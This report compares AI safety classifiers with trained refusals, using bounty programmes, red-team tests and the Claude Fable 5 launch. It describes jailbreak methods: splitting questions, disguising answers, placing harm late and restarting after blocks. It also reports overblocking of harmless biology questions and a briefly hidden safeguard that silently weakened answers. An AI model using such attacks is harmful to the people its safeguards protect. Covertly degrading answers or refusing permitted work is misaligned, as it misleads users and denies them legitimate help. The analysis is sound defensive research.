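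The remaining kind of attack is persistence, in which a blocked attacker tries again in a new conversation or from an earlier point in the same one. If each attempt had an independent 14% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 78%. At 0.5% per attempt, it would be 5% in ten attempts and 63% in 200.

In a real attack, the results of separate attempts are related. Repeating a prompt doesn't help against a prompt filter that always gives it the same score, but it may get a different answer from the model, whose refusals depend partly on chance. Attackers can also learn roughly which passage triggered the filter when a stream stops partway, whereas if the server holds the whole answer, they learn only that it blocked something. The natural defence is to watch for accounts that keep triggering blocks, which a provider can do wherever it places the filter.

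| Attack | Weakness it uses | Best-placed safeguard | Badly placed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces within one prompt | The filter judges each piece separately | Classifier that reads prompt and answer together | Prompt filter |
| Pieces over several messages | The filter judges each message separately | The model, or a filter that reads the whole conversation | Filter that reads only the latest message |
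| Disguised answer | The answer means little without the prompt | Classifier that reads prompt and answer together, perhaps with a probe | Classifier that reads only the output |
| Harm placed late | The safeguard acts mainly at the start | Streaming classifier or probe | Prompt filter, refusal training |
| Restarts after a block | Each attempt is judged afresh | Monitoring of accounts | Any safeguard limited to one conversation |

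### Refusals and classifiers on the same prompts

Sharma and colleagues made the most direct comparison of refusal training with separate classifiers. They took a random tenth of the prompts that human testers had written to attack Anthropic's first classifiers and ran them on four versions of the system. They counted an attack as successful if the answer scored at least half as high as a typical answer from a helpful-only model.

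The helpful-only model gave such an answer about 16% of the time. Refusal training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

In a second test, the researchers built attacks around ten questions about chemical weapons and set aside 5,681 that used methods absent from the classifiers' training data. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model with refusal training alone. With both classifiers, the rate was 4.4%, according to Anthropic's later summary.

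The same kind of model scored 14% in one test and 86% in the other mainly because the prompts differed. The prompts in the first test came from human testers who were trying to get past the classifiers, and many of them had changed the question so much that answering it would no longer reveal the harmful information. As a result, even a model with no safety training failed to give a sufficiently harmful answer to 84% of these prompts. For the second test, the researchers discarded every prompt that did not work on a helpful-only model, so nearly all the remaining attacks could succeed.

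Dividing each result in the first test by the helpful-only model's 16% gives a rough correction for this.

| System | Success on testers' prompts | Relative to the helpful-only model | Success in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 16% | 100% | Near 100%, by selection |
| Refusal training | 14% | 88% | 86% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 13% | Not reported |
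| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 3% | 4.4% |

After the correction, the two tests agree closely. This is partly luck, because the first test's percentages are rounded and the tests used different questions and marking rules. Still, both suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that could have worked, and that the classifiers stopped nearly all of the rest. Refusal training has improved a good deal since that model.

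The first test is weaker evidence for screening the streamed answer. The two classifiers together reduced attack success by 13.5 points, but 12 of those came from the input classifier, which runs before the model writes anything. The output classifier then stopped three-quarters of the attacks that still succeeded. The researchers did not report how the output classifier performed alone, and it might have caught many of the attacks that the input classifier stopped.

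Another of their results does favour checking the output. The output classifier caught a larger share of harmful answers when the attacks used unfamiliar methods. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new method changes the prompt much more than the answer, so the output was still familiar. They also suspect that some of these attacks made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

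### The first bounty programme

The prompts in the first test came from a programme that Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics and experienced red-teamers, and told them how the system worked. About 183 were active, which Sharma and colleagues defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. They estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and participants' own reports.

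Participants had to find a single method for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of points drawn from a helpful-only model's answers. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had scored at least half and could try once more, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

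None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

To estimate the practical effect, Sharma and colleagues used a simple model of a process in which every step must succeed. They assumed that an attacker gets detailed help with 60% of the steps and partial help with the rest, which gives a 50% chance of success on each. The chance of completing ten steps then falls from 60% without safeguards to about 7% with them. For 50 steps, they estimated a reduction of about a hundred thousandfold. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why partial answers are much less useful to an attacker than a method that always works.

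Many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggested. The most successful participants mostly reworded questions to seem harmless, or obtained very long answers that scored well because of their length. The researchers concluded that the grading had been easier to beat than the classifiers.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so no company could have offered it to customers. Anthropic's 2026 summary also reports that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers produced one universal jailbreak. This may be a different bounty programme from the one in the 2025 paper.

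### Four systems, 21 serious vulnerabilities

In their later work, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had people attack four systems that the company could deploy. There were now eight questions, and the top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Because people tested some systems more than others, they compared vulnerabilities per thousand attempts.

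| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 |

The last system, which Anthropic built for production, had the lowest rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, that many attempts would have produced about four, so finding one is not very surprising. The data therefore can't show that adding a probe made the system harder to break, but they do suggest that Anthropic drastically cut the computation the system needs without making it much easier to break.

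The evidence is better that reading the answer together with the prompt helps, since all three later systems do this. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest system's rate. If the true rate had not changed, a drop this large would occur about one time in 20.

However, the four systems also guarded three different Claude models. For the last two systems, Anthropic gave testers sample questions with marking guides, replaced four of the eight questions and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. The researchers found that the samples improved the quality of submissions, so the later systems may have faced stronger attacks.

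The count also doesn't reflect how serious each vulnerability was. Testers found four attacks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail, and they estimated that these took an average of 27 hours. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none on the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The production system's only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to discover.

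No participant in the cascade's bounty found an attack that made it answer every question in the detail of an unguarded model. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that it says produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A low rate of successful attacks in a bounty is therefore better evidence about people working by hand than about well-equipped teams.

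### What a disguise costs the attacker

Even when an attack gets past a filter, having to piece together a scattered question and disguise the reply may make the model reason less well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this by applying two attacks that did both to Claude Opus 4 as it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model normally got 74.2% right, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

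GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. The lost accuracy matters for weapons questions, because a novice usually can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. An attacker might get a full set of instructions and still fail because several steps were wrong.

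The second attack preserved much more of the model's ability than the first, which worried the researchers. A provider could tolerate some successful disguises if they always ruined the model's reasoning, but a determined attacker could probably find others that preserve even more of the model's ability. A more capable model might also perform better under the same disguise.

This test also did not include disguises that can only be understood with the prompt, such as replacing a few words with agreed substitutes. That seems less demanding than scattering a question and rewriting a whole answer, and might reduce the model's performance less. This is another reason for a filter to read the answer together with the prompt.

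### Testing Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 in June 2026 covered cyberattacks and put more weight on long tasks, in which the model writes code and runs commands. The safeguards use the same arrangement of a probe and a text classifier. Anthropic aimed for the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but did not expect them to be unbreakable.

AISI's red-teamers took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI called these results interim. It also warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

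Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, organised a bounty with Anthropic. In the public part, people attacked the older Claude Opus 4.8 behind safeguards nearly identical to Fable 5's. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of work and found two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. But participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

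Anthropic's automated attacker was a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7, with up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short cyber task. When the safeguards blocked it, it could go back or start again, and it could also divide the task into smaller pieces.

| Target model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 with its usual safeguards | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards | 57% |
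| Claude Fable 5 | 5% |

Restarting and dividing the task clearly worked against the older safeguards but rarely against the newer ones. The older models also had blocking classifiers for cyber tasks, so having a separate filter was not enough. Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from blocking a wider range of requests, including many that are probably harmless.

Several outside companies also ran attacks, mostly against Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt its method to the final safeguards. 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to obtain ransomware and failed. Its testers noticed that the classifiers reacted to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern of an attack once enough of its pieces had appeared. Defending against a harmful task split into pieces requires this kind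 of detection, which depends on the filter reading a long stretch of the conversation.

The US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 three days after its release, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and classified the jailbreak as minor. By 30 June, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

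Having separate classifiers let Anthropic close the gap in under three weeks without retraining Fable 5. The episode also shows why counting successful jailbreaks can mislead. Anthropic's draft scale grades each jailbreak from 0 to 4 by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is graded 0, however reliably it works.

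### Whether one company's tests are enough

Most of these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers on a few subjects. A critic could object that the company chose the questions, wrote the marking rules and had a commercial interest in the result. The subjects may also have been unusually well suited to filtering. Rules about nerve agents are easier to write than rules about harassment or fraud, and most users never ask about nerve agents, so a strict filter inconveniences few of them.

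Independent tests address part of the first complaint. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), published by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares the cost of reliably getting four companies' models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, with all four tested under the same conditions. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Both models that withstood the attacks have classifiers outside the model that can stop an answer partway. But four products are too few to separate the effect of a filter's location from the effect of each company's effort. Google has also installed probes in public versions of Gemini, so if the tested version had one, it was not enough to stop the attacks.

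AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system covered in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as Computer Weekly reported, though the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. In May 2026, AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

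Xander Davies, who leads that team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Companies therefore can't expect safeguards to improve just because their models do. The finding doesn't favour either placement, since refusal training and screening both take deliberate work to improve.

The complaint about narrow subjects is harder to answer. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories and used three other models to vote on whether each apparent success was real. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies over repeated attempts. The results are encouraging for a wider range of subjects, but the study tested complete systems, so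 it can't show whether the classifiers or the models' own refusals stopped the attacks.

Anthropic's system card compares Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model, on a set of harmful requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5, with its classifiers running, responded harmlessly to 96.94% of them. Mythos 5, tested without such safeguards, did so for 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. The classifiers presumably made no measurable difference because most of the requests fell outside the subjects they cover. These were plain requests, not jailbreaks, but the result suggests that on subjects the classifiers don't cover, someone who gets past the model's refusals may face no further check before the answer arrives.

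## Wrongly blocked requests and who can change the rules

The classifiers that made Claude Fable 5 hard to attack also blocked many harmless requests. The number of harmless requests a filter blocks depends on how accurately it applies its rules and how broadly the provider writes them. Supporters of separate classifiers point out that a provider can change those rules without retraining the model. Critics ask who decides the changes and whether users can see them.

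### From 44% to 0.05%

Anthropic's 2025 prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, and its successor raised the share of traffic refused by only 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% for the later system that combines a probe with a text classifier. They measured it in a December 2025 shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anyone.

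The last two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.38% is an increase over the refusals of a model without classifiers, while the 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged. The 2026 paper also lists 0.073% for its "last generation" system but cites 0.38% for that generation elsewhere. This is probably because the researchers built their own version of the older design for the comparison. Their version had a smaller output classifier, guarded a newer Claude model and covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones. They also set new thresholds for it and measured its refusals during its first week on production traffic.

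| System | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% | Share of traffic refused |
| Its successor | 0.38 points | Increase in the share refused |
| Older design, rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | Share of traffic refused |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | Share of traffic refused |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 0.036% | Share of traffic refused |
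| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 0.050% | Share of traffic flagged in the shadow deployment |

The newest system refuses about a third less traffic than the rebuilt one, a much smaller gain than the fall from 0.38% suggests. It also refuses more than the two systems before it, which fits the earlier finding that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifier did.

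The last four rates are close together partly because the researchers set the thresholds of the rebuilt system and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They set the threshold of the cascade's second classifier the same way.

These rates include justified refusals, so the share of traffic that the systems wrongly blocked must be somewhat lower. They also apply only to rules about weapons that could cause mass casualties, a subject few people ask about.

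### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day and its filter blocks 0.05% of them, or 5,000. If 100 of the day's exchanges are harmful and the filter catches 95 of those, the other 4,905 blocks are mistakes. Fewer than 2% of the blocks are correct, even though the filter wrongly blocks only about one in 2,000 harmless exchanges.

This happens because harmful requests are rare. The chance that a given exchange is harmful is 1 in 100,000 before the filter runs and about 1 in 53 after a block. A block is therefore strong evidence, but a provider that closed an account after a single block would punish about 52 harmless users for every harmful one. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only 95 harmless exchanges a day, or about one in every 105,000.

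The result depends heavily on the number of harmful exchanges, which no provider knows exactly. If there were 1,000 a day and the filter caught 950, 19% of its 5,000 blocks would be correct.

If a filter wrongly blocks one in 2,000 exchanges, an average user who sends 20 messages a day would be blocked by mistake about once every 100 days, which would hardly bother them. But a filter for chemical weapons makes most of its mistakes on people who ask about chemistry, so a toxicologist might be wrongly blocked several times in a morning while a novelist never is.

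### What a developer receives

When Claude itself declines a request, the developer's program receives ordinary text. A person can read the model's reasons, but the program has no simple way to tell the refusal from an answer.

A classifier's block is easier for a program to recognise. According to Anthropic's documentation, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", a category such as "cyber" and a one-sentence explanation, for example that the request could enable cyber harm. The web request still counts as successful, so a developer who monitors only for errors will miss the block. A refused request in an overnight batch also comes back marked as succeeded.

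The developer then has to reset the conversation by removing or rewording the message that triggered the block, or by clearing the history. If the program continues without a reset, Claude keeps refusing, presumably because the classifier rereads the same history with each new message. If the block was a mistake, the user may therefore lose a long, harmless conversation.

Resending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal. Anthropic recommends retrying it on a different Claude model. Its servers can do this automatically for most models, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 the developer's own program has to make the second request. The documentation describes this refusal signal for all models since Claude 4.

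A developer can thus decide what happens after a block, but Anthropic decides what the classifier blocks.

### One model with two sets of rules

Anthropic used that control when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user. The API refused flagged requests by default, but developers could switch on the fallback.

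Anthropic announced that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.05% for the weapons classifiers. If every session had 20 exchanges and fallbacks occurred at random, a 5% rate per session would mean that about 0.26% of exchanges triggered one. That would still be about five times the rate for the weapons classifiers, but the true ratio depends on session length.

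Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity classifiers on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. It also planned to give selected biologists access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still running.

Anthropic reports that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. When a fallback occurs, a capable model answers the user, which is usually more useful than a refusal.

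The arrangement also saved time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company instead released the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, then refined it while people used the model for other things. A biologist who got Opus 4.8 on 9 June was no worse off than on 8 June, though one paying Fable's higher price might disagree.

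The main weakness of this arrangement is that the dangerous abilities remain in the weights. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights, could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities. A thief would have the model without the classifiers and could train away the model's refusals.

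### Mistakes by design

A filter can block a harmless request because it misapplies a rule or because the rule is broad. If the filter on the detective novel's chatbot stops an answer about the gardener's weeds, it has misapplied the rule against naming the murderer. If the publisher sets the filter to block every question about the gardener, the filter follows the rule correctly when it blocks a question about the weeds.

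Many of Fable 5's wrongful blocks were of the second kind. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls this a "safety margin". The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the filter is likely to reach only the harmless material inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

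A wide margin is easiest to justify where helpful and harmful work look alike. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ that causes the disease they want to prevent. A malicious user can present dangerous work as research of this kind. A narrow filter would often have to infer the user's purpose, while a broad one can block the whole subject.

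Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

### What evaluators found

The same filters also affected independent evaluations of Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in another test, Agents' Last Exam.

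Vals AI, another evaluation firm, gave the model two scores. One included the fallback answers from Opus 4.8, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

| Test | With fallback answers | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely changed, but on GPQA Diamond the model fell from second place to 94th. That drop means Fable 5 refused roughly 40% of the benchmark's questions, if Opus 4.8 answered those about as accurately as Fable 5 answered the rest. These are four-option academic questions, and hardly anyone would need protection from the answers. A filter can therefore have a low average refusal rate and still make a model almost useless to one profession.

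Both scores are defensible. The first measures what a customer would get with fallback switched on, and the second what Fable 5 itself would answer for a developer who had not switched it on. Neither measures how well the underlying model would answer the blocked questions, and evaluators had no public access to Mythos 5.

Some evaluators also had trouble telling which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each fallback in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. An evaluator who missed the log entries would have credited both results to Fable 5.

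The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's 30-day storage of all traffic would have meant handing over secret test questions. Anthropic says it uses the stored traffic partly to find and reduce the filters' false positives.

### The limits that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that applied to requests for help in developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Unlike the other safeguards, these let the model answer but made its answer worse, without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage describing them in the 319-page system card.

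According to the original wording, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic might alter the prompt, add a steering vector (a list of numbers that pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction), or use a small set of extra trained weights. The company estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

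These measures acted on the model's input or inside its computation, so the weakened answer streamed without interruption, like any other. In the novel example, the chatbot would give the reader a vague account of the rake and let them assume it could do no better.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable 5 might speed up other developers' work on powerful systems that lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in slowing competitors.

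In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company said it hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time to get right. An attacker who sees a notice after every block can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the provider may need to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden safeguard gives the attacker less feedback, so it can be narrower.

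The policy drew fierce criticism. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, told followers that it was appalling to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared it would harm medical research that involves building AI.

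Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". The revised system card, with a change list dated 11 June, describes a classifier that visibly hands these requests to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do. Developers using the API receive a reason for the refusal.

The reversal dealt with the secrecy but kept the restriction, so Howard's objection still applies. But secrecy was the more serious problem for a safety filter. When a hidden safeguard wrongly catches someone, they can't tell and so can't complain, and the provider loses its best source of information about mistakes. Everyone else has reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, and the 0.03% estimate does little to reassure them because they can't check it.

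Visibility also has a drawback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers, as it had predicted when it argued for hiding them.

### How a government changed a filter

The order that took Fable 5 offline on 12 June was also about its filters. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that US officials feared hostile users could jailbreak the models. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could apply different filters to different customers, but it could not reliably check their nationality in real time, so the suspension affected everyone.

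Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the grounds for the directive. The government's letter gave no details of the threat, and the company had received only a verbal account of the jailbreak, which it described as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, hardly any new model could be released, because every safeguard in the industry has such gaps. This argument served Anthropic's interests, but the UK AI Security Institute likewise found that it could get past every system it tested.

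Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocked the reported technique, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, so the new classifier mainly protected the safety margin, while wrongly blocking more requests from ordinary programmers. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days users were complaining about blocks on basic biology questions and tighter limits on coding. Anthropic promised to get better at separating misuse from legitimate requests.

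Because the filter is separate from the model, a company can correct it quickly, but a government can also demand a stricter one on short notice. Officials did not have to wait for a new model, and Anthropic could not plausibly claim the change would take a year.

### Narrowing the rules

A provider can correct rules that are too broad, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier over several weeks in the summer of 2026. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

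On 7 August, Anthropic announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Users could now expect Fable 5 to explain laboratory results and symptoms, help students with biology and support doctors with more of their clinical work. It still handed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and said it would serve professionals in those fields through programmes that vet them first.

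The 85% drop is a company figure for fallbacks of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many of the removed blocks were mistakes or how many harmful requests now get through. But such a large drop in the same model, two months after launch, suggests that most of the original blocks happened because the rule was so broad.

The cybersecurity rules have also changed. According to Anthropic's system card for the later Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's but allow it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to do something close to this, which helped take that model off the market. Anthropic has since released another version, which its *Claude Fable 5.2* presents as the company's most capable model for technical work.

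### What a trained refusal offers instead

When a classifier blocks a request, the notice gives the user only a category and a generic sentence, which explain very little. A model that declines in its own words can name the part it won't help with and ask what the user needs. With safe-completion training, it can also provide the harmless part. A fallback to a second model restores some of these benefits, because that model answers according to its own training, but only if the developer or the product has switched the fallback on.

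Trained refusals also seem to cause fewer wrongful blocks in this family of models. Anthropic's system card reports that the model very rarely refuses harmless prompts about subjects in the company's general usage policy, where it mostly relies on its own judgement. That does not prove that training is more precise, because the model did not have to enforce a rule as broad as the one for biology. If Anthropic had trained Fable 5 to decline almost all biology questions, users would have been just as annoyed, and the company would have had to change the model to undo it.

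The same system card gives an example of how slow that can be. Before release, testers found that the model had become worse in some ways at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the Claude.ai system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, while the correction to the model's training had to wait for future releases. A system prompt is quick to change, but one written for Claude.ai does not reach businesses that use the model through the API.

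Anthropic replaced its cybersecurity classifier in under three weeks and its biology classifier in about two months. That speed gives people whose work a filter has wrongly blocked a strong reason to favor keeping the rules outside the model.

A provider's ability to change a classifier at any time can be a disadvantage for a business that has built a product on the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can adjust its classifiers whenever it likes, so any score that includes their effects may soon be out of date. A business that tests a fixed version of a model can expect its trained refusals to behave in much the same way next month, but if a classifier also screens requests, the business has to keep testing because the classifier may start to block requests it used to allow.
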